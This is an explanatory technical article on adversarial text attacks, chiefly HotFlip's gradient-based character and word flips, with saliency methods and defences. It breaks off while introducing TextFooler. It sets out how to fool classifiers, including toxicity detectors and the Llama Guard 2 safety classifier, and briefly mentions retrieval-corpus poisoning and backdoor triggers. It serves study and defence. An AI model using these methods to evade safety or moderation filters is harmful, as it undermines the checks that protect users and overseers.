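# Explaining and visualising adversarial attacks on text classifiers and reading-comprehension models

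## What a text attack changes and what an explanation of it must show

An adversarial text attack changes a few words or characters in a text so that a language-processing model gives a wrong answer. The idea came from image recognition, where research in 2013 showed that a small, well-chosen change to an image could fool a neural network, according to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an undated documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack. The change to an image can be too faint to see, but a reader can see a changed word. An explanation must identify the changed word and also show why that change, out of the thousands available, altered the model's answer.

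*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), which describes a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models, gives the example of a film review: "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" A sentiment model labels the review Positive, but labels it Negative when "inadequate" replaces "anyone". The attack leaves "interesting" and "recommend" unchanged, though most people would probably guess that those words determine the label.

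### Two kinds of model, five datasets

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list. It computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one; the probability of that label is the classifier's confidence. The film-review model has two labels. News classifiers often have four because AG News, a dataset of short news items, has four headings: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) built the dataset from the titles and descriptions of articles in a larger collection, with 30,000 training texts and 1,900 test texts per heading.

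Studies in this field often use two sentiment datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, with sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases inside them (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*). Researchers use it with either five grades, from very negative to very positive, or only two. IMDB contains film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A classifier can also take a pair of texts. In SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

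An extractive reading-comprehension model answers a question about a passage by marking a span of the passage, rather than by choosing from a list of labels. In practice, it predicts where the answer begins and ends. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In a typical example from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), the question is what Tesla spent Astor's money on, and the right span is "Colorado Springs experiments". An attack succeeds when the model marks a wrong span.

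### Tokens, embeddings and the input gradient

Both kinds of model process text as numbers rather than reading letters as a person does. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on those numbers. In Li and colleagues' 2015 experiments on SST, each word's embedding had 60 numbers.

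The loss measures how far the model's output is from a given label. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of that label. The loss for Positive rises from about 0.05 to about 3 when the model's probability for that label falls from 0.95 to 0.05. An attacker trying to change a prediction of Positive therefore looks for edits that raise this loss.

The input gradient describes how fast the loss changes as each number in an embedding changes. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token and $J$ for the loss. The input gradient at that token is

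$$\nabla_{e_i} J = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_{id}}\right),$$

one slope for each of the $d$ numbers. The model's ordinary training machinery computes these slopes for all tokens in one backward pass.

With an image, an attacker can use the slopes directly. The fast gradient sign method, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, set out in their review, moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

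$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

A small gradient step on an image's pixels produces another image that looks the same to a person. The same step on the embedding of "anyone" produces a list of numbers that matches no word in the vocabulary. Some researchers have attacked models by adding noise to embeddings, but nobody could type the result into the model as a sentence. An attack on real text has to replace one token with another. A gradient is reliable only close to where it is measured, so the gradient at "anyone" only estimates the effect of replacing it with "inadequate", and the attacker has to run the model on the edited sentence to check the estimate.

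Discreteness also makes every change to a text visible, whereas an image's pixel values can change without altering how it looks. An attack on text therefore needs a standard other than invisibility for what counts as a small change.

### What the attacker edits, and what the attacker can see

The smallest edit changes one character. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, and their classifier switched from World at 57% confidence to Science/Technology at 95%. The edit in the film review replaces a whole word. Edits can also delete words. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision. An attacker can also add text without changing the original words. In an example that Xu and colleagues reproduce,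 adding a sentence about a "Jeff Dean" to a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks changes a reading-comprehension model's answer from "John Elway", which is correct, to "Jeff Dean".

A character edit is usually expected to make the text look as if it has a typing error, and a word edit to preserve the text's meaning. Word edits are more troublesome, as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" flips the prediction, but it doesn't fool the model, because the sentence now expresses the opposite opinion and the prediction should change.

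The film review falls somewhere between a fair attack and that case. "I would recommend it to inadequate" is not grammatical English, and "inadequate" is itself a word of criticism. Given "interesting" and "recommend", a reader would probably still take the review as favourable, but might also wonder whether the writer had lost track of what they were saying. The changed prediction shows that the model's output depends heavily on this one position, but whether the meaning survived the edit has to be checked separately, by human judges or a similarity measure.

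Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only submit text and read the output. Attackers are usually limited to black-box access when a commercial system's owner keeps the parameters private. Anyone trying to explain a model without access to its gradients also has to work by testing edited texts.

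Researchers usually summarise an attack by its success rate, the share of attempted attacks that change the prediction as intended. This rate depends on which texts count as attempts. TextAttack gives the example of DeepWordBug, a character-level attack, on a small recurrent network (one that processes a text word by word) that classifies film reviews. The network misclassified 43 of 200 reviews before the attack, which skipped those. The attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The network still classified 29 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. Neither figure measures whether the edited reviews still read as the same reviews.

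### Which words, in what order, and why

An explanation of an attack may be an answer to any of three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

A word-by-word comparison of the original and edited texts shows which words changed, and it requires no knowledge of the model. In the film review, the changed word is "anyone". Finding the changes is hard only for someone who has just the edited text.

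Comparing the original and altered texts doesn't reveal the order of the edits, because the same edits made in a different order can produce the same final text. Finding the order requires an edit record, which lists each change in the order the attack made it, with the model's score after each. If the attack replaced ten words, the record may show that the first nine replacements barely moved the score, or that the first caused nearly all of the change.

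Explaining why the change worked requires evidence from the model. The common approach is to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction and shade the words accordingly, producing a saliency map. Several formulas for this contribution are in use, and they can give different results for the same sentence.

### Four measures of importance

In what follows, $F$ is the model's probability for the label it predicted, here Positive.

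**Leave-one-out importance** is the most direct. Delete one word, run the model again and record how far its confidence falls:

$$I_{\text{LOO}}(x_i) = F(x) - F(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. Suppose, with figures invented for the illustration, that the model gives Positive a probability of 0.96 for the whole review, 0.70 without "recommend" and 0.95 without "anyone". Then "recommend" scores 0.26 and "anyone" scores 0.01. A negative score means that the model became more confident when the word went away. Li and colleagues, whose 2016 version uses the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, found instructive cases of this in SST. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative sentence, "revelatory" had a score of −0.90: the model did better without it.

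The method needs no gradients, so it works on any model that outputs probabilities. It is still in use, for example in *AISA* (2026), which applies the same formula to written narratives about safety in highway construction. It requires one extra run per word, which means twelve for the film review and hundreds for a long article. It also removes only one word at a time, so if two words are each enough to produce the prediction, deleting either changes little and both look unimportant.

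**The plain gradient** replaces all those runs with one forward and one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced it for images. Near a given input, a linear function approximates the network's class score, and the weights of that function are the score's derivatives with respect to the input. A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Li and colleagues applied the same calculation to word embeddings in 2015.

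A word has many embedding numbers and so many derivatives, and somebody has to boil them down to one score. Two recipes are common:

$$I_{\text{norm}}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} F \rVert_2, \qquad I_{\text{dot}}(x_i) = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F.$$

The norm on the left measures the overall steepness at that word. It is never negative, so it cannot separate a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. Wallace and colleagues use this norm, with the gradient of the loss for the model's own prediction. The product on the right keeps the sign. By the linear approximation, it is the fall in $F$ when the word's embedding is set to zero. It therefore gives an estimate of leave-one-out importance that takes little computation, but the two differ because deleting a word also closes the gap between its neighbours. Feng and colleagues use the product in their deletion experiments and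 report that it gave the same words for removal as the exhaustive calculation.

The linear approximation can mislead, as an example in the 2015 paper by Li and colleagues shows. A simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but classified the second clause on its own as positive. The first clause must therefore have produced the negative classification, yet the saliency scores were high for the second clause and very low for "I hate the movie".

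**Integrated gradients** deal with one cause of such failures. A model's output can flatten out once the evidence is strong enough, and on the flat part the slope is zero however much the evidence mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy is to start from a baseline input $e'$ that carries no information, move in a straight line to the real input $e$, and add up the gradients on the way:

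$$I_{\text{IG}}(e_{ij}) = (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}} \, d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable case with baseline 0, half of the path is on the slope and half is on the flat part, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a credit of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores over all embedding numbers add up to $F(e) - F(e')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of it.

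For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They concede that no actual sentence corresponds to it, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Completeness also depends on summing the signed scores. If a tool reduces each word's scores to a norm, as Wallace and colleagues do for all their saliency maps, the word scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

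**SmoothGrad** addresses a different complaint, that raw gradient maps look speckled. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes them as noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjecture that the gradient fluctuates sharply between inputs that a person could not tell apart, so that its value at any one point is partly accidental. They add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, repeat this $n$ times and take the average:

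$$\nabla^{\text{SG}}_{e_i} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_i} F(e + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A norm or a product then turns the averaged gradient into a word score, as with the plain gradient. On images, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth, and they did not test the method on text. The text version adds noise to the embeddings, so it averages over inputs that don't correspond to actual sentences. A smoother map is easier to look at but isn't necessarily closer to what the model computed.

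### A map of one prediction and a test of another

All four measures describe the prediction for one text. Applied to the original review, they score "anyone" but not "inadequate", which the review does not contain. The attack could succeed even if "anyone" had a low score, because deleting the word may not change the prediction even when replacing it with "inadequate" would reverse it. The scores for one text also do not necessarily carry over to similar texts. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a SQuAD question and recomputed the leave-one-out scores after each removal. "Advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in a single step.

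An attack produces a second text and runs the model on it, so a change in the prediction is observed directly, not approximated. It shows only that this replacement was enough to change the prediction for this sentence. Researchers have disagreed about whether that counts as explanation. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that adversarial examples are usually better at exposing a model's flaws than at showing how it reaches decisions, while Wallace and colleagues offer attacks alongside saliency maps as a way to interpret predictions. Li and colleagues' view seems right for an attack on its own. The changed prediction for the film review does not show that "anyone" was the reason for the original Positive. To look for the reason behind the Negative, one can apply the importance measures to the edited review, with Negative as the label, and see whether "inadequate" ranks highest.

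## How the gradient selects a word and its replacement

The film review about two lovers has twelve words. If a model's vocabulary holds 20,000 words, an attacker can make nearly 240,000 one-word replacements, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model. HotFlip, a method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, estimates the effect of every replacement from one forward and one backward pass. They designed it for classifiers that read text character by character, but it also works on words with little change.

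### A flip as a vector

A gradient describes the effect of small changes in numbers, so the edit first has to become a change in numbers. HotFlip does this with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol that is present and a 0 for all the others. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ at position $i$ means subtracting 1 from the entry for $a$, adding 1 to the entry for $b$ and leaving the rest of the text alone:

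$$\vec v_{ib} = \big(\vec 0, \dots, (0, \dots, -1, \dots, 1, \dots, 0)_i, \dots, \vec 0\big).$$

In the edit from "mood" to "mooP", the −1 stands in the entry for "d" and the 1 in the entry for "P".

Adding this vector to the original text $x$ gives exactly the edited text, so the loss after the edit is $J(x + \vec v_{ib})$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line around $x$, estimates the change:

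$$J(x + \vec v_{ib}) - J(x) \approx \nabla_x J^\top \vec v_{ib} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

Only two slopes remain because every other entry of the vector is zero. "P" has a slope even at a position where the text has a different symbol, because the network multiplies each one-hot entry by that symbol's embedding whether the entry is 0 or 1. The backward pass therefore yields a slope for every symbol at every position.

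The attacker wants to increase $J$, the loss for the correct label. HotFlip therefore finds the largest difference over all positions $i$ and symbols $b$, which determines both the position to edit and the symbol to put there.

### The formula for words

For a word-level model, the alphabet becomes the vocabulary. The embedding at position $i$ is the sum of all the vocabulary's embeddings, each multiplied by its one-hot entry, so by the chain rule the slope for word $b$ is $e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$. Putting this into the difference above gives

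$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J,$$

the new embedding minus the old one, dotted with the input gradient. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula in this form to find the pair of position and token with the highest estimate, makes that replacement and repeats the process for further flips.

*CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack on systems that fetch documents for a language model, drops the original word's term and shortens the score to $e_b \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$. This doesn't change the ranking of candidates for a single position, because they all replace the same word and the dropped term is the same for each. An attack that compares different positions needs to keep the term.

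A toy case with two-number embeddings shows the arithmetic. Suppose a sentiment model gives "The food was fine" a probability of 0.90 for Positive, the correct label, which is a loss of about 0.11. The embedding of "fine" is (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−2, 1). The candidate "decent" has the embedding (0.5, 0.5). The displacement from "fine" is (−0.5, 0.5), and the estimated change in loss is

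$$(-0.5)(-2) + (0.5)(1) = 1.5.$$

The candidate "great" is at (1.5, −0.2), so its displacement is (0.5, −0.2) and its estimate is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. A negative estimate means "great" should make the model more confident in Positive. The attack selects "decent".

### Why the estimate needs a forward pass

If the estimate of 1.5 were right, the loss would reach about 1.61 and the probability of Positive would fall to 0.20, so the label would change. Suppose the attacker runs the model on "The food was decent" and finds that the loss has risen by only 0.4. The probability of Positive is then 0.60, so the label hasn't changed and the attack has failed.

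The gradient is the slope at "fine", but "decent" lies about 0.71 away, and the slope can change a good deal over that distance. Because doubling a displacement doubles the estimate, the extreme scores tend to go to distant words, for which the slope at "fine" is least reliable. Suppose a third candidate, "passable", lies closer to "fine", at (0.6, 0.2), and has an estimate of only 1.0 but a true effect of 1.1. Switching to "passable" would then lower the probability of Positive to 0.30. An attacker who trusted the ranking would try "decent", fail, and miss the edit that works.

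*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of word swaps with the true ranking. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. The models tested were dense retrievers, which match queries to passages, so the percentages may not hold for classifiers. Still, it seems sensible to use the formula to draw up a shortlist and the model itself to make the final selection.

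In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues tested that approach on a recurrent network that detects toxic comments. They note that the gradient estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", so their variant, HotFlip+, uses gradients to discard most candidates and then runs the model on many of the remaining ones. HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 character flips to change the label, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of ten, but took nearly three times as long per attack. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities and needed many flips, which raised both averages. On the other comments, the averages were closer, at 1.66 for HotFlip+ and 2.16 for HotFlip.

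Later methods have mostly kept the shortlist. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), AutoPrompt and GCG, which use the same kind of gradient search to write prompts, both test several candidates at each step. *GlitchMiner* searches only among nearby tokens, where the straight-line approximation is more accurate. In the toy case, such a limit could have ruled out "decent" and left "passable".

### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

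HotFlip treats an insertion as a flip followed by more flips, because every later character in the word moves one place to the right. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attack flips "t" to "!" in the fourth position and then flips the empty fifth position to "t". A deletion moves the later characters to the left. Turning "ships" into "hips" takes five flips, the last of which replaces the final "s" with an empty position. The estimated change in loss is the sum over all the flips:

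$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{j} \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j}^{(b_j)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{j}^{(a_j)}} \right),$$

where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the old and new characters at position $j$. An edit made of many flips has more terms and could win merely by being long. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide by the length of the edit vector, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips. The deletion in "ships" has to produce a summed estimate more than twice that of a single flip to rank equally with it.

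One change is often not enough. An attack could take the top twenty flips from the first gradient and make them all at once, but each edit alters the gradient everywhere, and a flip that looked useful at the start may do nothing after another one. HotFlip instead uses beam search. It keeps the $b$ most promising edited texts, computes a fresh gradient for each, extends them by one more change and again keeps the best $b$. If $\Delta_k$ is the estimated effect of the $k$-th change, computed from the gradient of the text that already contains the earlier changes, a sequence of $n$ changes scores

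$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k.$$

The score contains only estimates, but the forward pass on each surviving text also returns the model's actual prediction for it.

With a beam of width $b$ and a budget of $r$ changes, the gradient method takes $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact effect of every possible change at each step would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For a news item of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of ten and a budget of twenty changes, the gradient method needs about 200 passes in each direction, while exact testing needs 2.8 million forward passes.

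Using gradients to select words requires white-box access to the model. Attackers without it have to rank words in other ways, and those rankings also produce the edit records discussed in the next section.

### Results on AG News

The main experiment used a character-level classifier for AG News. The network built a representation of each word from its characters and then read the words in order. The attack used beam search with a beam width of ten and could change at most 10% of the characters in an item. A changed word had to be absent from the vocabulary, so that the edit would look like a typing error rather than a different word.

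Successful attacks changed an average of 4.18% of the characters when the classifier had to give the wrong label a confidence of at least 0.5. In an item of 200 characters, that is about eight. The flip from "mood" to "mooP" changed only one character, fewer than most attacks need. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. Even when the required confidence was 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items. Random character changes made without gradients did much worse.

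With flips only and no confidence requirement, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues then retrained the classifier with attacked texts among its training examples, a defence known as adversarial training, and the success rate fell to 69.32%. The classifier's error on ordinary news also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes left the success rate at 95.63%, and training with noise added to the embeddings left it at 87.43%, so text edits selected by gradient were the most effective training examples of the three.

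After training on attacked texts, the classifier still failed against the test attack more than two-thirds of the time. This seems to be because beam search would have slowed training. Training instead used a faster but weaker attack that makes all the top flips after one backward pass, while the test attack searched step by step.

The attacks barely changed how accurately human readers sorted news by topic. Crowd workers labelled 600 items, half of them attacked so that the classifier got them wrong. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the attacked ones. Topic labelling is a fairly weak test of whether the text still makes sense, since a reader can recognise a business story without following every sentence. Gil and colleagues found a similarly small drop for toxicity, with annotators marking 89.8% of toxic comments as toxic before an attack and 87.6% after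 it.

### Word edits under meaning constraints

A swapped word is a more serious change than a misspelling, so the word-level version of HotFlip has rules about which replacements it may consider. The old and new words must have embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way). They must also be the same part of speech, and the attack may not touch stop words such as "the" and "of" or swap one form of a word for another. *OutFlip* (2021) writes the first two rules directly into the maximisation:

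$$\max_{i,\,b} \; (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(a, b) \ge T, \;\; \text{POS}(a) = \text{POS}(b),$$

where $T$ is the similarity threshold and POS the part of speech.

These rules removed nearly all the attacks. Against a small convolutional network for two-label SST, Ebrahimi and colleagues could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, 2% of the test sentences that the network classified correctly. In one example, a scathing review called "enigma" a good name for a film so obtuse, and the attack replaced "good" with "terrific". The new sentence is at least as negative, but the stronger praise changed the label. This suggests that the network was adding up positive and negative words and largely missing the irony.

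The 98.16% and 2% figures don't show how much safer word-level models are, because the two experiments differ in dataset, network, budget and rules. A search under looser rules also does much better against newer models. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used gradients together with a language model that proposes replacements. Their attacks on toxicity classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used transformer models, succeeded between 32.6% and 69.1% of the time. One example replaces "observations" with "terms" to produce "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", which is strange English but still plainly an insult.

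### What a flip does inside the model

The formula shows that an edit raises the loss, but a changed letter affects the label through the network's internal representations. A word-level model usually maps any misspelt word to a single token for unknown words. A character-level model computes a separate representation for every string, whether or not it is a real word. Ebrahimi and colleagues took these representations from their news classifier and listed the vocabulary words closest to each edited word by cosine similarity.

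| Edit | Nearest words after the edit |
|---|---|
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| Alps → llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| ships → hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

Changing one character in "local" moved its representation close to those of "moral" and "coral", so the later layers received a representation more like those words than the original. Ebrahimi's explanation is that a character-level model can represent any string, so its representation space is denser than a word-level model's, and a small edit can move a word close to an unrelated one.

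The table illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how common it is, since it includes only edits after which the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours. The shift isn't always towards unrelated words, as the neighbours of "actr" all still concern acting. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found final-layer representations that looked alike but led to different outputs when copied from one context into another. An edited word could therefore stay close to its original on such a list and still change the prediction.

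No published study appears to have followed a HotFlip edit layer by layer through a modern transformer classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga came closest by studying attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one token's position to another. They set the output of each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and ran the attacked comments through the model again. In RoBERTa trained on the Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia comments, zeroing one head in layer 6 raised accuracy on attacked comments from almost zero by 70.4 percentage points. In BERT, zeroing one head in layer 9 raised it by 50.5 points. On ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, zeroing a single head never raised accuracy by more than 24 points.

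The 70.4 points may overstate how much of the attack acts through this head, because RoBERTa also relies heavily on it to recognise toxic comments. Without the head, accuracy on clean comments, half of them toxic, fell from 79.88% to 68.30%. Only 7.9% of the comments in the attacked pool were toxic, so most of the successful attacks must have made a harmless comment look toxic. Removing the head makes the model label more comments harmless, which corrects those errors whether or not the edit acted through it. In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's tests on Jigsaw, the benefit shrank as the share of toxic comments grew, which fits this explanation.

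They also examined Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Four of the five heads most involved in its errors on attacked text were in the first two layers, while the heads that mattered most for clean text were in layers 7 to 14. This is better evidence that the attack works through a separate part of the model, although they did not measure how much zeroing those early heads harms performance on clean text.

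In an earlier study, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) had GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, complete three-letter acronyms. They used gradients to find 1,000 replacements for the third word that made the model predict the wrong last letter. Words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented. The attention head that contributed most to the errors consistently pushed the prediction towards Q. This finding comes closer to an explanation than a score does, because it identifies a component and its mistake. However, the task was very simple, since the model had to predict only one letter in a fixed sentence pattern.

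Other recent studies trace the effects of particular words inside a model for different purposes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares pairs of verses that differ in one word, such as "bliss" and "joy", and copies the model's internal state at that word from one run into the other, one layer at a time. When the state for "joy" was copied in, a line that should have rhymed with "bliss" ended in "toy". Copying had a clear effect only in Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies backdoors, which are learned behaviours triggered by a particular phrase. Its heatmaps plot token position against layer and show that information about the phrase gathers at the phrase's last token, mostly in early layers. For an adversarial flip, the same kind of heatmap could show where the effect of the changed word first appears and how far it spreads.

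However, a traced example may not generalise. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a classifier that put the probability that a human-written article was machine-written at 0.007. Replacing 62 of the classifier's 9,216 internal values with those from a machine-written article raised the probability to 0.654. The same replacement changed the label for only 47 of 750 texts.

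Current language models also repair many misspellings. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition and inserted one random letter or digit into the definition's most important token. On definitions that each model had answered perfectly without the error, accuracy was 0.86 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.95 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The researchers then disabled the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to misspellings. In the smaller model, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell to 0.73, but accuracy on clean ones fell by even more, from 1.00 to 0.84, so these neurons evidently help process words in general as well as repair misspellings. Random errors are much milder than edits selected to do damage, so the results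 don't show that these models would withstand HotFlip.

### Does the size of the embedding matter?

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, propose a more general explanation, that an attack works when the attacked model's embeddings have the same number of dimensions as those of the model it was made for. They trained ten recurrent networks with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 dimensions, attacked each one and tried the resulting texts on all ten. On IMDB, accuracy fell to between 22% and 33% when the dimensions matched and stayed between 68% and 86% when they did not. The gap was much smaller on a dataset of tweets, where accuracy was 56% to 67% when the dimensions matched and 65% to 75% when they did not.

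The experiment cannot separate the effect of embedding size from the effect of testing on the network that was attacked, because the sizes matched only when the two networks were the same. The attack is a black-box method that replaces words only until the network's label changes, so its edits may be just enough to fool that network and fail on any other. Testing a separately trained network with the same embedding size would have distinguished the two effects. The results show that these attacks transfer poorly between separately trained networks, but they don't establish what role embedding size plays.

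### Perturbations that point at real words

HotFlip deals with the discreteness of text by considering only real replacements from the start. Another line of work moves the embeddings freely, which is useful in adversarial training but leaves nothing for a person to read. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, found a compromise. The embedding of each word can still come to rest between words, but it moves only in directions that lead to other words, and only within a set limit. The direction from the current word $w$ to word $k$ is

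$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\lVert w_k - w \rVert_2},$$

and the whole perturbation is a weighted sum of such directions,

$$r(\alpha) = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ come from the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights, rescaled to a fixed overall size. To save computation, the method is limited to the ten nearest words at each position.

If the weights start at zero, the slope for word $k$ is

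$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha_k} = \frac{(w_k - w)^\top \nabla_{w} J}{\lVert w_k - w \rVert_2},$$

which is HotFlip's estimate divided by the distance to the new word. The division removes the advantage of distant words. In the toy case, "decent" scores 1.5 / 0.71, or about 2.12, while "passable" scores 1.0 / 0.45, or about 2.24, and takes first place. It does so because it lies exactly in the direction of the gradient. The new ranking finds the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, whereas HotFlip's estimates the loss on arrival at the new word.

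Each weight belongs to a word, so the perturbation can be visualised. Sato and colleagues printed the sentence with a coloured bar beside each word. The bar contained the word the perturbation pointed towards most strongly, and its shade showed the strength. In a positive review, the bar beside "better" contained "worse". In a sentence with a grammatical error, the bar beside "practise" contained "play", which was the right correction. For comparison, they also visualised the older, unrestricted perturbations, using the word whose direction matched each one best. That method put a misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY" beside "practise".

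On two sets of film reviews, training with perturbations restricted to readable directions was at least as effective as training with unrestricted ones. On IMDB, a recurrent network's error was 7.05% with ordinary training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, the figures were 17.36%, 15.84% and 14.24%. But on DBpedia, a dataset of topic categories, the error with restricted perturbations was 0.99%, slightly above the 0.94% of ordinary training.

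The bar at each position shows only the strongest of up to ten directions that the perturbation mixes. The picture also doesn't show that all the words move at once, to points where no word lies. "Worse" beside "better" means that the loss rises in that direction, as it should in a working sentiment model, so it isn't a sign of weakness. To get an actual attack, Sato and colleagues replaced the word that had the largest perturbation and ran the model on the new sentence. In one case, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" changed the label from Negative to Positive. The edit preserved the meaning, so the new label is an error.

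### What the derivation explains

Anyone with the gradient, the embeddings and the list of permitted replacements can reproduce HotFlip's choice of "decent" over "great". Few explanations of a neural network's behaviour are as complete, but this one covers only the attack's selection. The formula takes the gradient of (−2, 1) at "fine" as given, so it doesn't explain how training and the intermediate layers produced that gradient.

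The selection also depends on the list of permitted replacements. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts HotFlip among the methods for explaining models and sketches a display that shades each token by its gradient. This display may not match the attack, because the darkest word may have no permitted replacement that is estimated to increase the loss, and the attack then changes a lighter word. To show why an edit was chosen, a display would need the score of the best replacement at every position, preferably with the change in loss measured by a forward pass.

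The gradient can also misrepresent the model. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment model altered so that its gradients were largest at stop words. HotFlip then tried to flip all the stop words before it reached the words that mattered to the prediction. The resulting list of words was nearly useless for understanding the model, even though the calculation was correct.

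## How attacks decide the order of their edits

An attacker who cannot read a model's gradients can still rank the words in a text by leave-one-out importance and edit the highest-scoring word first. Some attacks compute this ranking once, while others recompute it after every edit. Genetic attacks pick words at random without ranking them. The order of edits in a record therefore means something different for each kind of attack.

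### A ranking fixed at the start

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that ranks the words once and then replaces them in that order. Write $F_Y$ for the probability of the correct label $Y$, and $X_{-w}$ for the text $X$ without the word $w$. If deleting $w$ leaves the label unchanged, the word's score is its leave-one-out importance. If the deletion changes the label to $\bar Y$, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability:

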